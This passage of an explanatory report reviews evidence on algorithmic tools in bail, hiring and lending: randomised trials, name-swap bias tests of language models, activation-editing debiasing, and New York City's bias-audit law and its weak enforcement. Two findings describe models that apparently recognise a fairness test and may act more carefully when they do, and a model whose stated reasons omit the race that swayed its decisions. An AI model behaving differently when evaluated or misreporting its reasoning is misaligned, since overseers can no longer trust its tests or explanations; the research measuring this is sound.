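Virginia's tool for sex offenders led to lower incarceration rates and shorter sentences overall, even though all it could do was raise the guidelines' maximum recommended sentence for people with higher scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. This is close to Albright's explanation of what happened in Kentucky, though in Virginia it remains a hypothesis.

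### A randomised trial and the right comparison

All these studies infer the effect of scores from a change in policy or a cutoff. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides a more direct test. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes the trial as the first real-world randomised test of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. In randomly selected cases, the judge at the defendant's first hearing received a recommendation and scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used risk assessment tool. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave on a written promise to return. In the other cases, the judge decided without the scores.

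In preliminary data from a randomized trial of about 1,900 cases, showing judges the scores had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Some evidence suggested that the scores led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated risky, which would widen an existing difference between the sexes. The scores had little effect on racial differences. Random assignment makes it unlikely that other differences between the cases explain these results, but a trial of this size could miss modest effects. Judges may also have learned how the tool rates defendants and applied the same reasoning in cases where they did not see the scores, which would make the two groups look more alike.

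In *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024), Imai and his colleagues returned to the trial to compare decisions made by the judge alone, by the judge with the scores, and by the recommendation alone. The trial had no group in which the recommendation took effect automatically, but the researchers could calculate it for every case and examine those where it disagreed with the judge. If it called for cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, they could see from the records whether the defendant then got into trouble. If the judge imposed cash bail against the recommendation, nobody knows what the defendant would have done with a signature bond, so the researchers could calculate only a range for the recommendation's accuracy.

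The scores did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have led to worse decisions than the judges made, whether or not they saw the scores. The recommendations also tended to call for unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. These findings are compatible with the New York simulation because the tools were different. The simulation tested a machine learning model built for that purpose, while the PSA adds up points for nine risk factors and a further formula turns its scores into a recommendation.

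An accuracy comparison between judges and algorithms also has to hold the release rate constant. A judge who releases 60 of 100 defendants will usually see fewer missed court dates than an algorithm that releases 80, even if the judge chooses badly. Researchers who compared the two at the same release rate in one American bail system found that 90 percent of judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. Banning overrides in that system would improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse.

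A tool's effect on a disparity is the difference between the gap people produce when they use it and the gap they produce without it. A score that fails a fairness test may still reduce a disparity in court if it replaces more biased judgments, and passing the test does not rule out an increase. The COMPAS error rates in Broward County cannot be used to measure this effect because they do not show how judges would have treated the same defendants without the scores.

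### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Recruiters can be much more compliant than Kentucky's judges, at least in an experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among candidates for 16 occupations in 1,526 hiring scenarios. The candidates' résumés were of similar quality, and their names and affinity groups indicated whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured one race.

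Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations favoured no race. With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90 percent of the time, a result that *BiasLab* (2026) cites. The recommendations could influence participants even when they thought the advice was poor or unimportant. First taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status made participants up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes.

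The experiment is strong evidence that a biased recommendation can create a disparity that people would not have produced on their own. The experiment probably overstates how often real recruiters would comply. When candidates are equally qualified, a participant loses nothing by accepting the recommendation. A recruiter who has to work with the person hired, or explain the choice to a manager, has more reason to disagree. The 90 percent figure is also the maximum across conditions, not the average.

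A biased model does not always make the final choices more biased. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) reports on 38,400 judgments by people who matched short biographies to occupations, with or without help from one of three models. More accurate models improved people's accuracy, but some models reduced the bias in people's choices while others increased it. An employer would have to test the recruiter and the model together to know which effect to expect.

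### Interviews conducted by AI

The largest field experiment found benefits from using AI in a different role, interviewing applicants. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company that randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The 48 vacancies were all for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). The company received 70,884 applications, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 it assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026).

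In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, 18 percent more likely to start work, and 17 percent more likely to be hired and still employed after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. In a later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) added that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. They attribute the gains to interviews that were more consistent across applicants but still adapted to each person's answers, which gave recruiters more relevant information.

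The company assigned interviewers at random, so the experiment can show that the AI interviews caused the increase in offers. It provides little evidence about AI that scores or rejects applicants, since people made all of those decisions. The result also may not apply to jobs where interviewers look for something other than conversational skill.

In a survey, applicants reported gender discrimination half as often after an AI interview as after a human one, Jabarian told Chicago Booth, the business school where he works. This is encouraging, and because applicants were randomly assigned to the two kinds of interview, it is a fair comparison of how they felt they had been treated. But applicants can seldom tell whether a recruiter marked them down because of their sex, and they may suspect a human interviewer more readily than a machine. Testing whether AI interviews reduced discrimination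 in hiring would require comparing the gap in offer rates between women and men in the two groups.

Other evidence suggests that human assessors are a poor standard of neutrality. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which applicants submitted interview answers online. Human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that were absent from the AI's.

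## Language models as screeners of applicants and borrowers

Pymetrics trained a separate model for each job. Employers can skip that step by using a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which its developer has already trained on a vast amount of text. The employer writes an instruction, called a prompt, pastes in a job advertisement and one or more résumés, and asks for a score, a yes or no, or a ranking. Some systems instead use a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers, then rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description. A lender could give a language model an applicant's income, debts and loan request and ask for a decision and an interest rate.

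Researchers test these models much as Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers. They change only the name or another sign of race or sex on a résumé or loan application and compare the answers. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes.

These experiments tested models without examining decisions about real applicants. An employer's prompt may be quite different from a researcher's, and a recruiter may overrule the model, although people often follow biased recommendations. The lending experiments are even further from current practice. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, do not expect lenders to use off-the-shelf language models for mortgage decisions, and Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, call their test a worst case.

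A name-swap test also detects only one kind of problem, which is a model treating two applicants differently when only their names differ. This resembles disparate treatment. The test would miss a model that gives too much weight to a qualification that one group has less often.

### The first tests

In March 2024, Bloomberg reporters put demographically distinctive names on equally qualified résumés and asked GPT-3.5, then the most widely used version of OpenAI's model, to rank them for jobs such as financial analyst, according to The Business of Fashion. Bloomberg's article, quoted in FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024), reported that over 1,000 rankings the model favoured some groups' names often enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination. Lerner disputed that the differences were statistically significant in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, a post on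 a recruiting company's blog.

Later that year, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The University of Washington announced the results in *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), and the researchers explained them in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, published by Brookings. White-associated names did better in 85.1 percent of the tests for race and Black-associated names in 8.6 percent. There were 27 tests for sex, one for each combination of model and occupation, and women's names did better in only 3. These figures measure how consistent the preferences were, not how large they were.

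Bowen's team took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what rate. In further experiments, they replaced the applicant's stated race with a name or a city, or added an instruction against bias:

| What the model received | Black applicants' approval rate compared with white applicants' | Black applicants' interest rate compared with white applicants' |
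|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points lower | 35 basis points higher |
| Race stated, told to "use no bias" | No significant gap | 14 basis points higher |
| Race stated, told to obey fair lending laws | About 2.5 points lower | About 25 basis points higher |
| Name only | 1.3 points lower | 10 basis points higher |

Bowen and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and all of them recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants when the prompt stated their race. When the prompt gave only a city, one model recommended rates 6 basis points higher in the city with the state's largest Black population share than in the city with the smallest.

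A lender would not normally give its software an applicant's race, so the results for names and cities are more relevant to practice. Those gaps are much smaller, but still larger than the 1-basis-point gap that Bhutta and his colleagues found between Black and white borrowers at real lenders. The short instruction against bias worked better than the legal one and eliminated the approval gap.

### Newer models

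In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan ran name-swap tests on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They matched fictitious candidates to about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and asked each model whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name.

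Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. With GPT-3.5, the white-named candidate alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black-named candidate alone in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. That is similar to the gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found at large American employers. Newer models gave different results:

| Model | White rate minus Black rate | Male rate minus female rate |
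|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and none of the 12 tested for sex favoured men. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.0 points, from Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest in favour of women was 5.8 points, from Claude 3 Haiku. Both gaps were close to zero for GPT-5.4 mini.

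Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then improved, but they did not test this explanation. GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023, so the evidence for a change of direction is weaker than the evidence about newer models. Favoring Black or female candidates over otherwise identical applicants would also be disparate treatment.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients that asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four people. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference by race or sex.

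In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by only 0.2 percentage points, and a gap much above half a point was unlikely given the margin of error. Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction. These results are reassuring for simple requests, but they come from only 12 basic profiles in each field, and names were the only sign of race or sex. For rankings of borrowers and patients, the test was too imprecise to rule out differences as large as those in earlier research.

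The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their names. On average, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four. An employer who always lists applicants alphabetically could therefore give some of them a small, arbitrary advantage. Shuffling the order and asking the model again would be an easy precaution.

### Why the results conflict

The age of the model explains only some of the disagreement. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An, Huang, Lin and Tai report asking five models to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. Women received higher scores and Black men lower ones. One of the five was GPT-3.5, which preferred men when Gao and his colleagues asked it for a yes or no.

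The results also depend on what the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked them to estimate a salary. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior hiring expert. The male versions received a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1 to 3 percent. A plausible reason is that the models learned from their training text that men earn more and repeated this when asked about pay.

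The male and female versions in that experiment also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When Keita and colleagues used the same wording for both sexes on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the wording.

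A single model can favour different groups on different questions. Cook and Kazinnik asked a small Mistral model about Black and white loan applicants with the same credit score. At low scores, it recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants, but was more confident that the lender should approve them. A study of approvals alone would therefore have found the opposite preference from a study of rates alone.

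Researchers have also suspected that models favour minority candidates when they rate people one at a time, but penalise them when they rank people together. An earlier study by Lukk found this pattern in requests for charitable aid. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medicine and did not find it.

Their experiment did show that rankings of nearly identical résumés can be hard to interpret. When ties were allowed, the models ranked otherwise identical candidates equally every time, whether they differed in race or only in a detail such as a hobby. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. The ties might mean that the models had no preference, or that they were careful because the test was obvious.

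To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed stronger and weaker candidates and gave each race an equal share of every quality level and list position. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2 percent of the time, and their rankings still showed no significant racial difference. Earlier studies that forced a model to rank identical candidates may have measured little more than the effect of list position.

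Results can also vary with the job and the comparison. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without them. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. A Claude model scored a well-qualified human resources candidate higher with either a male or a female name than with no name. Comparing only named résumés would miss such effects.

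*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of wording in job advertisements. Six models played job seekers and rated their interest in each job from 1 to 10. For advertisements with coded language that suggested exclusion, the models gave their lowest ratings, about 6.8, when playing Black men or women. The test concerns who might apply, not whom a model would select.

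### When anti-bias instructions fail

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that anti-bias instructions such as Bowen's "use no bias" can work in a simple test and fail in a more realistic one.

Researchers used 111 real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked several models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of principles. With little other information in the prompt, racial gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

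Karvonen and Marks then added an employer's name and location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points when given details about Meta. The gap for Mistral Small, a model anyone can download, rose from 2 to 11 points. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and some combinations of model, instruction and company had gaps of up to 15 points.

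The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's description mentioned people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted all the language about diversity, the gaps stayed about the same.

When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for 63 résumés on which it changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and none mentioned race or sex.

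Removing names might not help, because models also responded to membership in an alumni group at a historically Black college. Some of that effect could reflect differences between the colleges, although Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of similar standing and location.

The experiment was not fully realistic, since it covered one occupation and generally left out a detailed job description. It also used models from 2025 and earlier. The newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested might do better, but their results do not establish this because the short prompts did not include a company's culture or a demand for the top 10 percent.

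Instructions also had mixed effects in lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had denied. Each application came from a neighbourhood with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers made a second version of each that kept the applicant's finances the same but changed the neighbourhood to a mostly white one with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area.

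Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7 percent of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but only 34.0 percent when the same applications listed a white neighbourhood. Across all the states and groups in the study, the average gap in denial rates changed with the instruction:

| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
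| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 points | 5.6 points | 14.1 points |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The fourth model, from Mistral, had almost no gap in denials but gave different reasons for them. Among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it cited "Other", a vague reason that an applicant can do little with, for 51 percent of the versions from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 8 percent of the matching versions from white neighbourhoods. A general instruction to be fair made this disparity in reasons more common across the four models.

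The size of the gaps is not a reliable forecast for real lenders. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, which standard mortgage software may not use, and left out credit scores, so the models had less relevant information. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that most of the models had not been trained on, which could have weakened the anti-bias instructions.

### Editing the model instead

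Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove information about race and sex inside the model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and recalculates it in a series of layers. The researchers edited the activations in four steps:

1. They ran the model on artificial decision scenarios involving different groups, such as Black and white people, and calculated the average activation for each group.
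2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its usual spread. After rescaling the result to length 1, they had a direction u that tracks the difference between the groups.
3. They found the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. Whenever the model processed a résumé, they moved each activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

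Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along u. Suppose the average position is 6 for one group and 2 for the other, so b is the midpoint, 4. The edit moves an activation at 5.5 and one at 2.5 to 4, and changes nothing at right angles to u. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and sex in every layer.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when college membership was the only clue to race, although the researchers had calculated the direction from different texts. They measured the cost with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

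| Model | MMLU score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

For three of the models, this loss is small. Gemma 3 12B's loss of 3.7 points is harder to dismiss, but MMLU does not test whether a model can choose good employees, so it is still unclear how much the loss would matter to an employer. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 points.

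An employer can make this edit only if it has access to the model's internal calculations. Downloaded models allow this, but customers of commercial services such as ChatGPT generally depend on the developer to make the edit.

Cook and Kazinnik tried a related method in lending, with less success. They gave downloadable models the applicant's race and added a correction to the models' activations. This reduced racial gaps in loan terms by a third on average and by 70 percent in the best case.

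Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found that a model can pass a name-swap test while representing race internally. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with Black-associated and white-associated names and found no racial gap in approvals. But the model's activations for the two groups differed, and the difference grew through most of its layers. The researchers could reverse nearly all of the decisions they targeted by adding a magnified version of that difference to the activations in certain layers.

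The experiment magnified the difference by 5 to 40 times, so it shows that the information could influence a decision, not that it normally does. The finding is still a reason for a lender to repeat a name-swap test when it changes its prompt, because Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that an ordinary change of context can make a hidden difference affect decisions.

### Results on real applications

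The closest thing to deployment data comes from Eightfold, which sells hiring software. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) ran nine general-purpose language models on about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024. They removed names and other personal details, and counted a candidate as selected if a model's score was at or above that model's median score. The employers had already made their decisions, so the models' scores did not affect them.

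Eight of the nine models had an impact ratio below 0.8 for at least one racial group. The lowest ratio for Eightfold's own product, Match Score, was 0.957. Match Score also more accurately predicted which candidates would advance or be hired, with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the best language models.

GPT-4o selected 76.6 percent of Asian candidates, 68.5 percent of white candidates and 65.9 percent of Black candidates, so the ratios above do not mean that the models preferred white candidates. The selection rate for Black candidates was 96 percent of the rate for white candidates. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, 0.774, compares Native American candidates with Asian candidates, with a margin of error from about 0.70 to 0.85.

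With names removed, the differences must come from the rest of the application. They could reflect relevant experience or details that act as proxies for race, and Anzenberg and colleagues did not adjust for qualifications to find out which. All of them worked for Eightfold, so they had a commercial interest in showing that its product was better. The accuracy comparison may also favour Match Score if recruiters saw its scores when choosing whom to advance, because the scores would then have influenced the outcomes they were tested against.

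## Bias audits required by law: New York City's experience

Eightfold tested its product and published the results voluntarily. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require employers to publish such tests of commercial hiring software. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has put a summary of the results on its website.

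The City Council passed the law 38 to 4, according to Fortune (2021). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, then wrote detailed rules over two rounds of public comment and twice postponed the start date.

### Which tools count

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, category, ranking or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The department's rules define that phrase narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it does one of three things:

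- It relies on the tool's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion it reached in another way.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a résumé score, an interview and a work sample, with weights of 40, 30 and 30 percent. If a tool produces the résumé score, the tool needs an audit because its score has more weight than any other criterion. If the employer changes the weights to 35, 35 and 30 percent, the résumé score no longer has more weight than the interview, so the employer can skip the audit.

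The rules also do not cover formulas in which people chose all the inputs and weights, or software that looks for potential candidates who have not applied.

Each employer decides whether its tool meets the definition, and outsiders can't easily check. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The formal weight given to a tool's output is also a poor guide to its influence on decisions. In Kyra Wilson's experiment, biased recommendations swayed people even when they considered the advice unimportant.

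Employers and vendors pressed for a narrow law. Groves and colleagues, cited in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), analysed the public comments and found that industry lobbying had shaped both the definition of a covered tool and the choice of protected groups. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, criticised the omission of age and disability when the bill passed. She told Fortune that the council had weakened the bill until it required little of employers beyond complying with existing civil rights law.

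### What the auditor calculates

If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two.

If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can be misleading because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them are men, the impact ratio for women at the interview stage is 0.33.

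Auditors normally have to use records of real applicants. An employer without enough records can use test data, but must explain how the data was generated.

An auditor can also combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. For example, if a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, the impact ratio there is 0.50. If the auditor adds records from other employers, where the tool selected half of 10,000 men and half of 10,000 women, the combined ratio is 0.99, and the company can post that figure on its website.

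The calculations exclude applicants whose sex or race is unknown, though the employer must publish how many there were. The auditor can also omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The summary must still include the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. One example in the rules is an audit of a "culture fit" score, in which 75 percent of Hispanic men and 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, giving Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the department has confirmed in its guidance that employers need not act on an audit's results.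 By contrast, some news outlets reported in 2023 that companies now had to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

The law relies on publicity. At least ten business days before using an automated hiring tool, employers must tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which characteristics it assesses. In theory, applicants can avoid employers with poor audit results, and employers will choose fairer tools to attract applicants. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

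### How many employers have published an audit

By September 2023, about ten weeks after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* could report results from only five companies. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent).

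These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, sent their notices by email, or posted the audit where the students did not find it. Some may not have known about the law, or may have decided not to publish an audit after seeing its results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but cannot tell whether an employer with no visible audit has broken the law.

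Gerchick's team made the most thorough search for published audits, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one. More than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applications, but many of these systems may not score anyone or may not meet the city's definition, so the comparison is weak evidence about compliance.

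The city keeps no central collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, erasing the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers could save a copy. An applicant or researcher who wanted to know whether a tool had improved would often have no earlier audit for comparison.

### Why published audits look good

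The 18 employers in the students' search had posted 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios. Of these, 96 percent were above 0.8.

One likely reason is that employers with bad results have more to lose by publishing them than by withholding them. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use is a separate violation, so an employer that used one tool illegally for a year could in theory owe almost $550,000. But an employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives applicants and regulators evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost much more. It may be cheaper to decide that the tool falls outside the law, or never to commission an audit.

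Suppose 100 employers use covered tools. Sixty of them have impact ratios that are all above 0.8, and the other 40 have at least one below. If 12 of the first group and one of the second publish their audits, 12 of the 13 published audits, or 92 percent, will show every ratio above 0.8, even though this is true of only 60 percent of the employers.

Nobody knows how large this effect is in New York. The tools might have small disparities, since many vendors design them to meet the four-fifths rule. Pooled data can also hide large gaps, as it did at pymetrics. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting data and worried that the loose rules would let dishonest companies choose whichever data looked best.

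Missing demographic data can also make an impact ratio misleading. Suppose an audit covers 500 men, of whom the tool selected 250, and 500 women, of whom it selected 225. The impact ratio for women is 0.90. The tool also assessed 400 people who did not state their sex. If half of them were women, and the tool selected 60 of those women and 120 of the men, the true selection rates were 41 percent for women and 53 percent for men, and the impact ratio was 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fail the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data of this kind, but they did not show that the tools did fail.

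Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules, but her team's recommendations for a central archive and a standard format are hard to object to. They would not solve the selection problem on their own, because employers could still decide they have nothing to submit. The city could also require each large employer to list its hiring tools and explain why it considers any of them exempt. An inspector would then have a statement to check even when there was no audit.

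### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the city's enforcement of its bias audit law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that his auditors called the enforcement "ineffective".

The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide for employers. Few applicants would know they had grounds to complain, since an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to tell them about its software. Those who did complain might not have got through. State auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's information line, and only three reached the right department. One operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer accused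 of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the state's auditors examined the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. The department did not use its internal workbook for such reviews or seek the help available from the city's technology office.

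All 32 companies came from lists of employers that researchers already knew had published audits. The review therefore shows that the city missed problems among employers that had at least tried to comply, but it does not estimate how many others should have published an audit and did not. The 17 problems are only potential violations, because nobody has ruled on them.

The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. Without investigations of its own, it would have difficulty finding such evidence. Wright and colleagues had thought the law did not allow the department to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that it did.

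Of the auditors' 13 recommendations, the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, closer reviews of published audits, and checks that employers renew their audits every year. But it refused to investigate all the potential violations, to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. The last refusal matters most because it leaves employers that don't publish audits at little risk of enforcement.

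That may be changing under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division since he took over, and that algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), which covers a council hearing in October, reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing laws the city already has.

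The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how automated tools affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees. None of these steps changes what an auditor must calculate or gives employers a standard to meet.

### Whether the tool works

Audits under Local Law 144 compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Even if the law were better enforced, the audits would not measure whether the people selected do the job well.

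Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of each would do it well. One tool selects 50 men and 50 women by lottery, so about 20 of each 50 would do the job well. Another tool also selects 50 of each, but 35 of each 50 would do the job well. Both tools have an impact ratio of 1, and their audits would be identical.

A vendor can improve its audit result by making its tool worse. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the impact ratio is 0.70. If the vendor replaces a random half of the tool's decisions with a lottery that selects 40 percent of each group, the rates become 45 and 37.5 percent and the ratio rises to 0.83.

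Narayanan considers this a central failing of bias audits. He argues that many hiring tools may not work, and says that, as far as he knows, no vendor has let outsiders test its tools' validity, meaning how well their scores predict an outcome such as job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that assesses applicants on video, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Other tools judge people by games, such as one in which players decide how long to wait before popping a virtual balloon. He thinks vendors have used bias audits to reassure customers while avoiding the question of whether their tools work.

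US discrimination law seldom forces the issue either, since an employer whose tool shows no disparity never has to prove that it is job-related.

An employer could test validity by scoring new recruits, hiding the scores from managers, and comparing the scores with the recruits' performance a year later. This is harder than calculating an impact ratio, because the employer would have results only for people it hired and managers' ratings might be biased. But large employers have the records to do it, and the city could ask them to publish the result next to the impact ratios.

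Narayanan's scepticism applies more to some tools than to others. Li, Raymond and Bergman, for example, compared their models' scores with later job performance and found fairly encouraging results in a small sample. Narayanan acknowledges that ordinary interviews are not very effective, so a weak tool may select workers about as well as the process it replaces. He thinks such a tool still does harm, because applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what will score well.

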